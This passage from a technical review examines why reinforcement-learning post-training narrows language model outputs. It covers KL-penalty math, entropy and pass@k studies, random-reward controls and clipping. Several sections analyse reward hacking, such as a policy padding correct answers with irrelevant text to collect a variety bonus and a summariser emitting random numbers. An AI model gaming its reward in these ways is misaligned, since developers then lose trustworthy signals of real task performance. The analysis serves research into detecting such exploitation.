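Stories can also converge in structure while measures of wording and meaning still show variety. For example, the stories that all ended in a wedding party could still differ in characters, settings and vocabulary. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Both patterns became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Earlier work had judged that diversity by vocabulary and embeddings. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes the related criticism that such measures do not specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. The workshop paper attributes the convergence to training that exploits implicit preference signals, but calls this diagnosis preliminary. Counting openings or emotional arcs also detects only patterns that someone has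 thought to look for.

High entropy can be a sign of worse output. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, tracked models as they learned to do household tasks in a text-based simulation and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell at first, while the policy learned the required format, then repeatedly surged and subsided. During the surges, the models repeated more sentences within a response and more often selected product attributes that did not appear on the webpage. A developer who watched only entropy might have mistaken these surges for a recovery in variety.

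Li and colleagues attribute the surges in entropy to successful and failed attempts having similar internal representations in the model. When training makes a failed attempt less likely, it also lowers the probability of similar attempts that succeeded, which spreads probability over many poorer outputs. Some responses with repeated sentences still complete the task and earn reward, so training reinforces the repetition, which can persist after entropy has fallen again. The task reward may be accurate in scoring these attempts as successes.

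The table lists what each measure can detect and what can make it misleading.

| Measure | What it detects | What fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | Changes in length, synonyms, templates that recur across prompts, surges of poor text |
| Distinct-n | Reuse of words and short phrases | Changes in length, paraphrases, gibberish |
| Self-BLEU | Similar wording in pairs of outputs | Paraphrases, different answers in the same wording |
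| Self-repetition | Phrases of four or more words that recur across outputs | Shorter tics, very short outputs, changes in length |
| Compression ratio | Repeated text anywhere in a set of outputs | Changes in length, paraphrases, repeats that are far apart |
| Part-of-speech templates | The same sentence structure with different words | Genres with a standard form, habits from pretraining |
| Average embedding distance | Outputs that are similar in meaning | An unsuitable embedding, loss of some kinds of output when many remain |
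| Vendi score | The effective number of different outputs | An unsuitable definition of similarity |
| Effective number of solutions | Loss of correct methods | Errors in judging correctness or grouping methods, repeated style |
| Mutual information or retrieval test | Outputs that ignore their prompts | Boilerplate that restates the question, fixed wrong answers that differ by prompt |

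## Does training on a correct reward also narrow outputs?

Training with an accurate grader can still make a policy's outputs less varied. Training is meant to remove wrong answers, which itself reduces variety, but it often makes some right answers rarer too. Part of the reason is the training objective, whose optimal policy has an exact formula.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, let R(y) be the reward for output y and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the training objective is

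J(π) = Σ π(y) [R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

To find its maximum, multiply each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β ln(G(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖G).

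The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore G itself. In the ratio between two outputs, Z cancels:

G(y₁)/G(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and an accurate grader scores one of them 0.1 higher.

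| β | Odds in favour of the better answer | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ to 1 | practically 100% |

Developers often use the settings at the bottom of this table. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, they now favour a small fixed β, and many recipes for training on verifiable rewards have no KL term.

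*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. That is true but helps little in practice. At odds of 22,000 to 1, the second answer has about a 0.3% chance of appearing even once in 64 samples.

### What the formula does and doesn't predict

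GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this ratio that solving the training problem correctly naturally reduces variety. The title is broader than the result, which holds only when the penalty is weak and the rewards differ, as in the table, or when the rewards are equal but the reference model strongly prefers some of the good answers. In the version published at ICLR in 2026, they say that common settings "tend to specify" a concentrated distribution. A stronger penalty can preserve several good answers, but it also leaves more probability on bad ones.

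Equal rewards are standard in mathematics, where a verifier gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. The exponential is then the same for all correct answers, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same as in the reference model for any β. Suppose the reference model solves the problem of counting integer pairs by factoring in 30% of samples, solves it with the quadratic formula in 2%, and gets it wrong in 68%. With β at 0.1, the best policy makes almost no errors, and uses factoring about 94% of the time and the quadratic formula about 6%. Total entropy falls because the errors are almost gone, but the ratio between the two methods is still 15 to 1.

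The formula therefore explains why training on equal rewards fails to correct a lopsided preference, but not why training often makes the preference worse.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2, with full reward for either. They used several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. This was not exploitation, because every answer was graded correctly and a policy that always answered 1 earned no more than one that mixed the two. But the collapse went further than the formula predicts, unless the initial preference was extreme.

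A small calculation shows how training can overshoot in this way. It treats the integer-pair problem as a choice between factoring, the quadratic formula and a wrong answer, and gives each option a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the option's probability. Without a KL penalty, each update changes a logit in proportion to the option's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. The average starts at 0.32, so factoring's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.30 × 0.68 and the quadratic formula's at 0.02 × 0.68, which is 15 times slower. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, factoring is about 62 times as likely as the quadratic formula, which has fallen from 2% of samples to 1.4% even though the grader always marked it correct.

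*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the goal of maximising expected reward causes the narrowing, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure without removing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that probabilities become proportional to rewards and two equally good outcomes become equally likely.

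Others attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL, the usual form of KL divergence, which has a reputation for fitting one peak of a distribution and missing the rest. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing reverse KL with other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reputation comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, to complicated data. A language model is flexible enough to match a distribution with several peaks under either form of KL, and they find that the other form, forward KL, also fails to favour a rarer answer when rewards are equal. The disagreement matters for choosing a remedy, but none of these explanations requires the grader to make mistakes.

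### Changing the reward to keep good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and adjust the reward. By the ratio above, two outputs are equally likely under the best policy when

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β [ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂)].

The paper's method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), makes this hold for every output above a chosen reward threshold. In each batch, the anchor z is the output above the threshold that has the highest probability under the reference model. MARA gives every output y above the threshold a reward of R(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)] and leaves the other rewards unchanged. In the integer-pair example with β at 0.01, the quadratic formula's reward would rise from 1 to about 1.027, just enough to cancel the 15-to-1 preference.

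On the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced a nearly even mix with no loss of correctness. The results were less consistent for a chat model trained against a reward model. MARA scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL on a second reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It also produced slightly more distinct kinds of answer per prompt, 4.1 and 4.6 against 4.0. But variety measured with embeddings was no higher than under GRPO, and it was lower for all the trained models than for the untrained one.

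MARA spreads probability over whatever answers the grader scores highly. These are good answers if the grader is accurate, but they would include any trick that earns a high score if it is faulty.

### Entropy in mathematics and code

The best large-scale evidence comes from mathematics and programming, because answer keys and test suites are mostly reliable. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose these tasks to avoid reward exploitation. They trained 11 models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without a KL penalty.

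In every run, token entropy dropped sharply at the start and then declined to nearly zero. Accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a mathematics model trained with GRPO. The model's entropy began at about 0.25, fell steeply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. Low token entropy is therefore a poor sign of exploitation, because it is common even when the grader is sound.

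Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H with the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. As entropy falls to zero, exp(H) falls to 1, so accuracy approaches a ceiling of b − a. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The choice among three training algorithms made no difference to the curve.

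As in the three-option calculation, entropy falls when outputs that are already likely earn above-average rewards, and rises when unlikely ones do. A competent model is usually more confident when it is right, so an accurate grader mostly rewards outputs that were already likely. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model in training consistently gave higher probability to its successful rollouts than to its failures. They use this to explain why entropy falls under GRPO even though the advantages in each group average zero.

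Cui and colleagues caution that the curve relating entropy to accuracy isn't universal, since studies with other models or training data have found different patterns. Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy by controlling entropy directly. When entropy fell below a target, they updated the policy only on rollouts with below-average rewards, and when it rose too high, only on those with above-average rewards. Training kept improving the model for up to four times as long before it levelled off. The share of 2025 AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 50% higher than with the baseline method. The curve therefore describes what happens when nobody intervenes, and not every model has to lose entropy to become more accurate.

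Low entropy may cause problems besides reduced variety. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning a model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right.

### Does training lose solvable problems?

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, shows more directly than entropy whether a model has lost anything useful. Suppose an untrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The trained model has the higher pass@1, at 45% compared with 17.5%, but its pass@64 is 50%, compared with about 98% for the untrained model.

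Real models show the same crossing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts before training than after. In another run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

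With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the original model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. The same crossing appeared on programming problems, where answers must pass a set of tests and are much harder to get right by guessing.

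Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When the researchers sampled more randomly from the trained model to match the original model's entropy, it did slightly better but still solved fewer problems than the original. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but don't teach it to solve new kinds of problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting point. Cui and colleagues accept that a ceiling exists when entropy runs out, but attribute it to how entropy behaves in language models, not to a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

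Later experiments support the view that coverage depends on how a model learns from the reward. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy and moves the model's parameters towards the alterations that scored well. Both methods used rewards from a verifier and the same amount of computation. After training on school arithmetic, the GRPO models fell below their starting points on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, although GRPO raised pass@1 more.

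Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, kept GRPO but gave more weight to unusual correct solutions. A language model sorts the rollouts for each problem by their main idea, and a rollout's advantage shrinks as its group grows. This resembles the bonus that DiverseGRPO gives to unusual images. For one model on AIME problems, pass@k averaged over all values of k up to 256 was 0.302 before training, 0.273 after ordinary GRPO and 0.335 with the extra weight for rare solutions. On medical cases, the three scores were almost the same, at 0.682, 0.686 and 0.690, so GRPO doesn't always reduce coverage.

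A policy trained on a correct reward can therefore stop producing some valid solutions, but this isn't inevitable. How many it keeps depends on other features of training.

### When narrowing ends in failure

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (October 2026), Huang, Xu and Li reported a more drastic outcome after training models from two families with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Accuracy on 2026 AIME problems dropped abruptly under all five recipes after a long period of apparent success.

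Their explanation relies on "strategies", their term for groups of rollouts that training makes more or less likely together. To find these groups, they compare the parameter changes that would make each rollout more likely. If the changes for two rollouts point in similar directions, reinforcing one also reinforces the other. On a mathematics benchmark, the groups largely matched solution methods that a person would recognise.

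The researchers use this definition to prove two results. First, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and response length, training very probably concentrates nearly all of the probability for a problem on one strategy. Second, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate over a varied set of problems, and that minimum rises with accuracy. Training therefore eventually leaves the model with too few strategies, and its accuracy falls.

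Low entropy doesn't always end in sudden failure. The theory allows for exceptions, and the runs by Cui and colleagues levelled off over 2,400 steps instead of crashing. But Huang, Xu and Li show that a warning sign of collapse can appear without any exploit, so it doesn't necessarily mean the grader is faulty. They propose an index for each group of rollouts, ‖Σvᵢ‖² / Σ‖vᵢ‖², where vᵢ is the direction in which the model's output scores would have to move to make rollout i more likely. The index is 1 if the directions are unrelated, and 8 if all eight rollouts in a group share the same one. During GRPO training it crossed an alarm threshold of 1.013 early on, well before accuracy fell.

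### Harmless and costly narrowing

Some of the variety lost in these runs was not useful. Yue and colleagues note that models with no training beyond pretraining often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples. A policy that stops giving such responses, or always puts its final answer in the same place, has less varied outputs but can solve just as many problems. The narrowing is harmful when the policy loses valid solutions.

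Developers can start to separate the two by leaving out the wrong answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured variety among correct rollouts only, using eight samples per problem. In one comparison on six sets of mathematics problems, GRPO lowered all three diversity scores on every set. On school arithmetic, the embedding-based score fell from 0.032 to 0.016. Removing errors can't explain that drop, but a more uniform way of writing up the same solutions could.

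The next step is to compare solution methods, as Yu and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues use the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 as an example. Losing one of two ways of writing out the quadratic formula does no harm here, but a model that can no longer factor has lost a method that another problem might require.

A method that stops appearing may still be available on request. If a model can still factor a quadratic equation when prompted, its preference for the quadratic formula is much less of a concern. Huang, Xu and Li prompted their models to use particular strategies and found that different strategies became harder to elicit as training went on. They therefore reject the idea that the policy was only pruning unnecessary methods.

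All of this narrowing can happen within single prompts, while answers to different prompts stay as varied as before. The answer to one mathematics problem is usually wrong for the next, so an accurate verifier penalises a policy that gives the same answer to both. It does not penalise a shared opening sentence or set of headings, as long as the final answer is right. When rewards barely differ between rollouts, it also does little to stop the template collapse that Wang, Gui and colleagues found in Sokoban. But if a policy keeps earning full reward for giving the same complete response to unrelated problems, it is implausible that the grader is correct.

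## Can formulaic outputs come from the training data or the algorithm?

A policy's outputs can be formulaic before reinforcement learning starts if the policy learned from repetitive text. The algorithm that updates the policy can also make outputs more alike, even when the rewards are random. A developer who sees only the finished model could easily mistake either effect for reward exploitation.

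### Variety lost before reinforcement learning

Researchers can find out which stage of training reduced a model's variety by measuring that variety after each stage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) did this for a series of models under controlled conditions. It measured the spread of next-token predictions separately from the variety of complete outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently. The stage that looks responsible may therefore depend on which kind of variety researchers measure.

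*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* gives a more detailed breakdown, based on 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3. Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without sampling rollouts for a grader to score. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in average embedding distance between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's distance, over 15 tasks.

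| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest effect on the Instruct line and slightly increased the variety of the Think line's outputs. The researchers link Think's steep early loss of variety to its fine-tuning data, about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models. The Instruct line, which began from the fine-tuned Think model, supports this explanation. Further fine-tuning on answers from a wider range of models raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the original level, so imitating more varied text can evidently undo part of a collapse.

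The averages hide some large effects of reinforcement learning. On school arithmetic, it removed 37% of the original variety from the Instruct line. Wrong answers also inflate RL-Zero's 93%, because they add variety and those models solved only 50% to 61% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 93% for Think. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one set of programming problems.

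Other models lose variety at a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, between 40% and 79% of the questions in one benchmark got answers that all had essentially the same meaning. The stage responsible varies between models, so a developer has to measure where their own model loses variety.

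A stock pattern can sometimes be traced to particular documents. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Someone who saw only the model's outputs might have suspected that a reward model favored such stories. But if another model wrote the training documents, a grader may still have contributed to the pattern. For example, mentions of goblins entered the fine-tuning data for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after an earlier reward had encouraged them.

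Narrow fine-tuning can also make the reinforcement learning that follows less effective. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two coding models for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained the results with GRPO. For the Qwen model, longer fine-tuning cut the best pass@10 reached under GRPO from 0.806 to 0.481. Checkpoints with lower entropy before GRPO tended to do worse afterwards, and adding a KL penalty did not fix the problem. The other model, DeepSeek-Coder, improved under GRPO from every checkpoint. A developer who started logging variety at the first GRPO step would see a repetitive policy that barely improves, but would miss that it was already repetitive before GRPO began.

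### A collapse blamed on the wrong training method

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from Conjecture, wrongly attributed text-davinci-002's fixed answers to RLHF. The mistake was reasonable. Pretraining rewards a model for being as uncertain as the data warrant, whereas reinforcement learning has a reputation for destroying entropy, so a model that strongly favoured 97 as a "random" number looked like a product of reinforcement learning. The model still favoured one number when the prompt described rolling a fair die, although the favourite was then the highest number.

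A follow-up, Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples rather than training it with RLHF. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, did not collapse onto 97 when given the random-number prompt. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned models.

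The follow-up also re-examined a story about a lawyer hired by an AI, which kept ending with the lawyer walking out. The older model davinci, which had received neither kind of fine-tuning, ended the story with a departure in six of ten completions. This comparison is weak because the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which reduces variety in any model, and because text-davinci-002 was built on a different model. But it does show why a recurring ending needs a baseline, since some of what looked like a product of fine-tuning may have been the most likely continuation without it.

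The correction doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of formulaic outputs in other models. Readers of the follow-up replied that text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002. Human raters' tastes could also have influenced text-davinci-002 without any reinforcement learning, because it learned to imitate samples selected using their ratings.

Formulaic outputs are still common. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases the most likely option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would halve that gap but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces this to instruction tuning, which can include both imitation and reinforcement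 learning.

### When raters prefer the familiar

Human preferences may themselves be a source of sameness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that is familiar and predictable. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a model that has only been pretrained, and ε is noise. The weight α measures how much raters favour typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

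π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Without the bias, γ is 1, and answers of equal quality keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Suppose that model tells one coffee joke four times as often as another that is just as funny. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the ratio becomes 16 to 1. If α is four times β, γ is 5 and the ratio becomes 1,024 to 1. A slight preference for familiar text can therefore determine which of several equally good answers the trained model gives most often, and the effect is largest when the KL penalty is weak.

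To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a pretrained model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. These estimates show that the preference exists, but not how much narrowing it causes. They can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

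Rewarding a preference for familiar wording is a grading error if correctness is the whole task, as the test assumes, because raters then give extra credit for something irrelevant. But people asked about helpfulness may be right to prefer familiar wording, since it is often easier to follow. Pairs matched for correctness can still differ in clarity, so α probably measures some real quality along with the bias.

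Formulaic outputs may not come from errors in the reward model. A reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would still reproduce the raters' taste, and Skobelev and colleagues note that gathering more preference data doesn't remove the effect.

Whether a policy exploits raters by producing familiar outputs depends on the task. Psychologists have found that people judge statements to be more truthful when they are easy to process. A rater who accepts a false claim because it sounds familiar has made an error that a fact-checker could expose, and a policy that earns reward from such claims is exploiting the raters. With a joke, the rater's enjoyment is most of what there is to measure, so a preference for a conventional joke is accurate feedback. But as with OpenAI's goblins, the rating doesn't measure how the rater would react to hearing the joke for the tenth time.

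Typicality bias may also leave a model able to give less typical answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. The Olmo 3 researchers concluded that changing how a model is used could not undo the collapse by itself. But they tested a different change, making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning, so their result doesn't rule out recovering diversity with a better prompt.

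### Rewards that carry no information

The algorithm's own contribution is clearest when the reward is meaningless. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English translation model with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes each sampled token more likely in proportion to its reward. The model's BLEU score against reference translations rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a reward based on translation quality, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1.

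The researchers suspected that training had merely sharpened the model's distributions, giving more probability to tokens that were already likely. In a simulation, they applied one update with the constant reward to each of 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

Sharpening can happen under a constant reward even though the updates average out to zero. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.9 and token B has 0.1. If the policy samples A, the gap between their logits grows by 0.2 times the step size. If it samples B, the gap shrinks by 1.8 times the step size. The average change is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8, which is zero, but nine updates in ten widen the gap. Translation training rarely revisits the same context more than a handful of times, so in many contexts the policy never samples the less likely token and the gap only widens.

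Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the conclusion that rewards hardly matter. When they adapted a model to a new kind of text, a real reward raised BLEU from 20.35 to 22.62 with the basic method and to 27.08 with the best one. A constant reward did not raise BLEU, but it sharpened the model more than any other method they tried, increasing the average probability of the most likely token by 115%, compared with 89% for the real reward under the basic method. On text the model already knew, the constant reward increased that probability by only 1%.

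A constant reward can't be used to test GRPO, because equal rewards give every rollout an advantage of zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used random rewards, giving each rollout a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1 regardless of its content. After 300 steps, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

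The random rewards also strengthened the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% before training to over 90% afterwards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, so using code more often should improve accuracy. If those two accuracies stayed fixed, going from 65% to 90% would add about 8 percentage points, and using code every time would add 11.5. The habit can therefore explain only part of the improvement.

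Researchers still disagree about the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable verifiers, describes three competing explanations: a bias in GRPO, test questions that had leaked into the model's pretraining data, and the strength of the starting model. As evidence of leakage, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains also largely disappeared on a newer competition set. Whichever explanation is right, the policy converged on Python even though the random reward did not favor it.

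### How clipping narrows outputs

The suspected bias in GRPO comes from clipping, a safeguard that applies when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion since the batch began, GRPO stops pushing it further in that direction. With a limit of 20%, a token at 80% can rise to about 96%, while a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry amplifies whatever the model already tends to do.

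Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed the upper and lower clipping limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Under random rewards, the unclipped part of the update has no effect on entropy to a first approximation, so any systematic change comes from clipping. The upper limit lowers entropy by limiting how much the probability of unlikely tokens can rise, and the lower limit raises entropy by limiting how much that probability can fall. This happens because pretrained models put most of their probability on a few tokens, and the researchers show that the effects need not occur with other distributions. They also found that adjusting the limits controls entropy with real rewards. Two teams using the same grader and data could therefore get different amounts of repetition if they set the limits differently.

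Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes outputs more deterministic. But they calculate that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal, and they report that lower entropy alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which is unexpected under Shao and colleagues' explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the effect of random rewards also depends on when in a model's development they are applied. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, while some from a later stage reached high accuracy with random rewards. These disputes are about accuracy and don't affect the shared finding that clipping can reduce the variety of outputs even when rewards are random.

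### Random rewards as a control

A run with random rewards is a control experiment for formulaic output. No phrase, layout or method gets a higher average reward than any other, so the grader has no error for a policy to exploit. A habit that spreads anyway must come from the starting policy, the algorithm or chance. With random rewards, Qwen's use of Python rose from 65% to 90%. If an AI judge had assigned the rewards, an investigator might well have attributed the rise to the judge scoring code more highly.

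To use the control on a suspected exploit, a developer would train the same starting policy on the same prompts with the same settings, once with the real grader and once with random rewards. If a stock phrase spreads about equally in both runs, there is little reason to think the grader caused it. If it spreads only with the real grader, the reward is probably responsible, but it could be a correct reward that favours a correct form. The control can separate training artefacts from effects of the reward, but distinguishing benign convergence from exploitation still requires a gold grader.

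The random-reward run may also make more updates than the run with the real grader. With eight rollouts per group and a 50% chance of reward, fewer than 1% of groups receive eight identical rewards, so the random run keeps updating throughout training. With a real grader, more groups receive identical rewards as the policy improves, and those groups stop producing updates. A 50% random reward could therefore exaggerate how much narrowing the algorithm causes. Shuffling the real rewards within each group would be a closer match, since it keeps the number of rewarded rollouts but breaks the link between reward and content. The developer would also need several runs, because a single run might amplify a phrase by chance.

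### A collapse that may not have paid

Sometimes a run fails, and people call the repetitive result an exploit. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes an attempt to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance between the summary's length and 20 characters, so the best possible score was 0. The policy ended up filling its 256-token limit with random numbers, whatever the prompt.

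That output is formulaic, but it scored badly. A string of 256 tokens has at least 256 characters, so its reward was −236 or lower, while an empty response would have earned −20. The post reports that the reward and its spread went flat less than 1% of the way through the data, and it mentions no earlier rise. Once all eight rollouts in a group had the same length, their advantages were zero and only the KL penalty still acted on the policy. *RAGEN-2* links a similar situation to template collapse. The zero advantages explain why the policy kept producing this output, but not why it started.

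Whether the run involved any exploitation depends on the length of the first summaries. If most were shorter than 256 characters, the switch to numbers lowered the reward, and the collapse was simply a training failure. If they were much longer, the switch raised the reward. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a summary that used all 256 tokens would have run to about 1,000 characters and scored about −980. Replacing it with single digits would have raised the score by more than 700 points without making the summary any better, which is exploitation. It would still have been incomplete exploitation, because the policy could have scored higher by writing any 20 characters and stopping.

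## Can a grader be exploited while outputs stay varied?

A policy can exploit its grader without its outputs becoming more alike, and in one documented case exploitation made them more varied. A developer who looked only for repetition would miss this kind of exploitation.

### When variety earns reward

In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the narrowing of outputs that reinforcement learning often causes. They sampled several responses to each prompt and rewarded the policy for both quality and differences in meaning between the responses. On school arithmetic, they first measured quality only by whether the final answer was correct. The policy learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then started on a multiple-choice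 question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

The formula for the variety bonus explains why this paid. Let L be a table of the similarities between the k responses to a prompt. The bonus for response i is

α · ln[det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)],

where L₋ᵢ is the same table without response i, I is the identity matrix and α sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose all four responses to a problem are correct. Three are the same, with a similarity of 1, and the fourth has so much unrelated text that its similarity to the others is 0. With α at 1, the fourth response gets a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69, and each of the others gets ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Under GRPO's usual scaling, the padded response then has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Without the bonus, all four would have an advantage of zero. Once the policy reliably solves a problem, therefore, the variety bonus determines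 the whole update.

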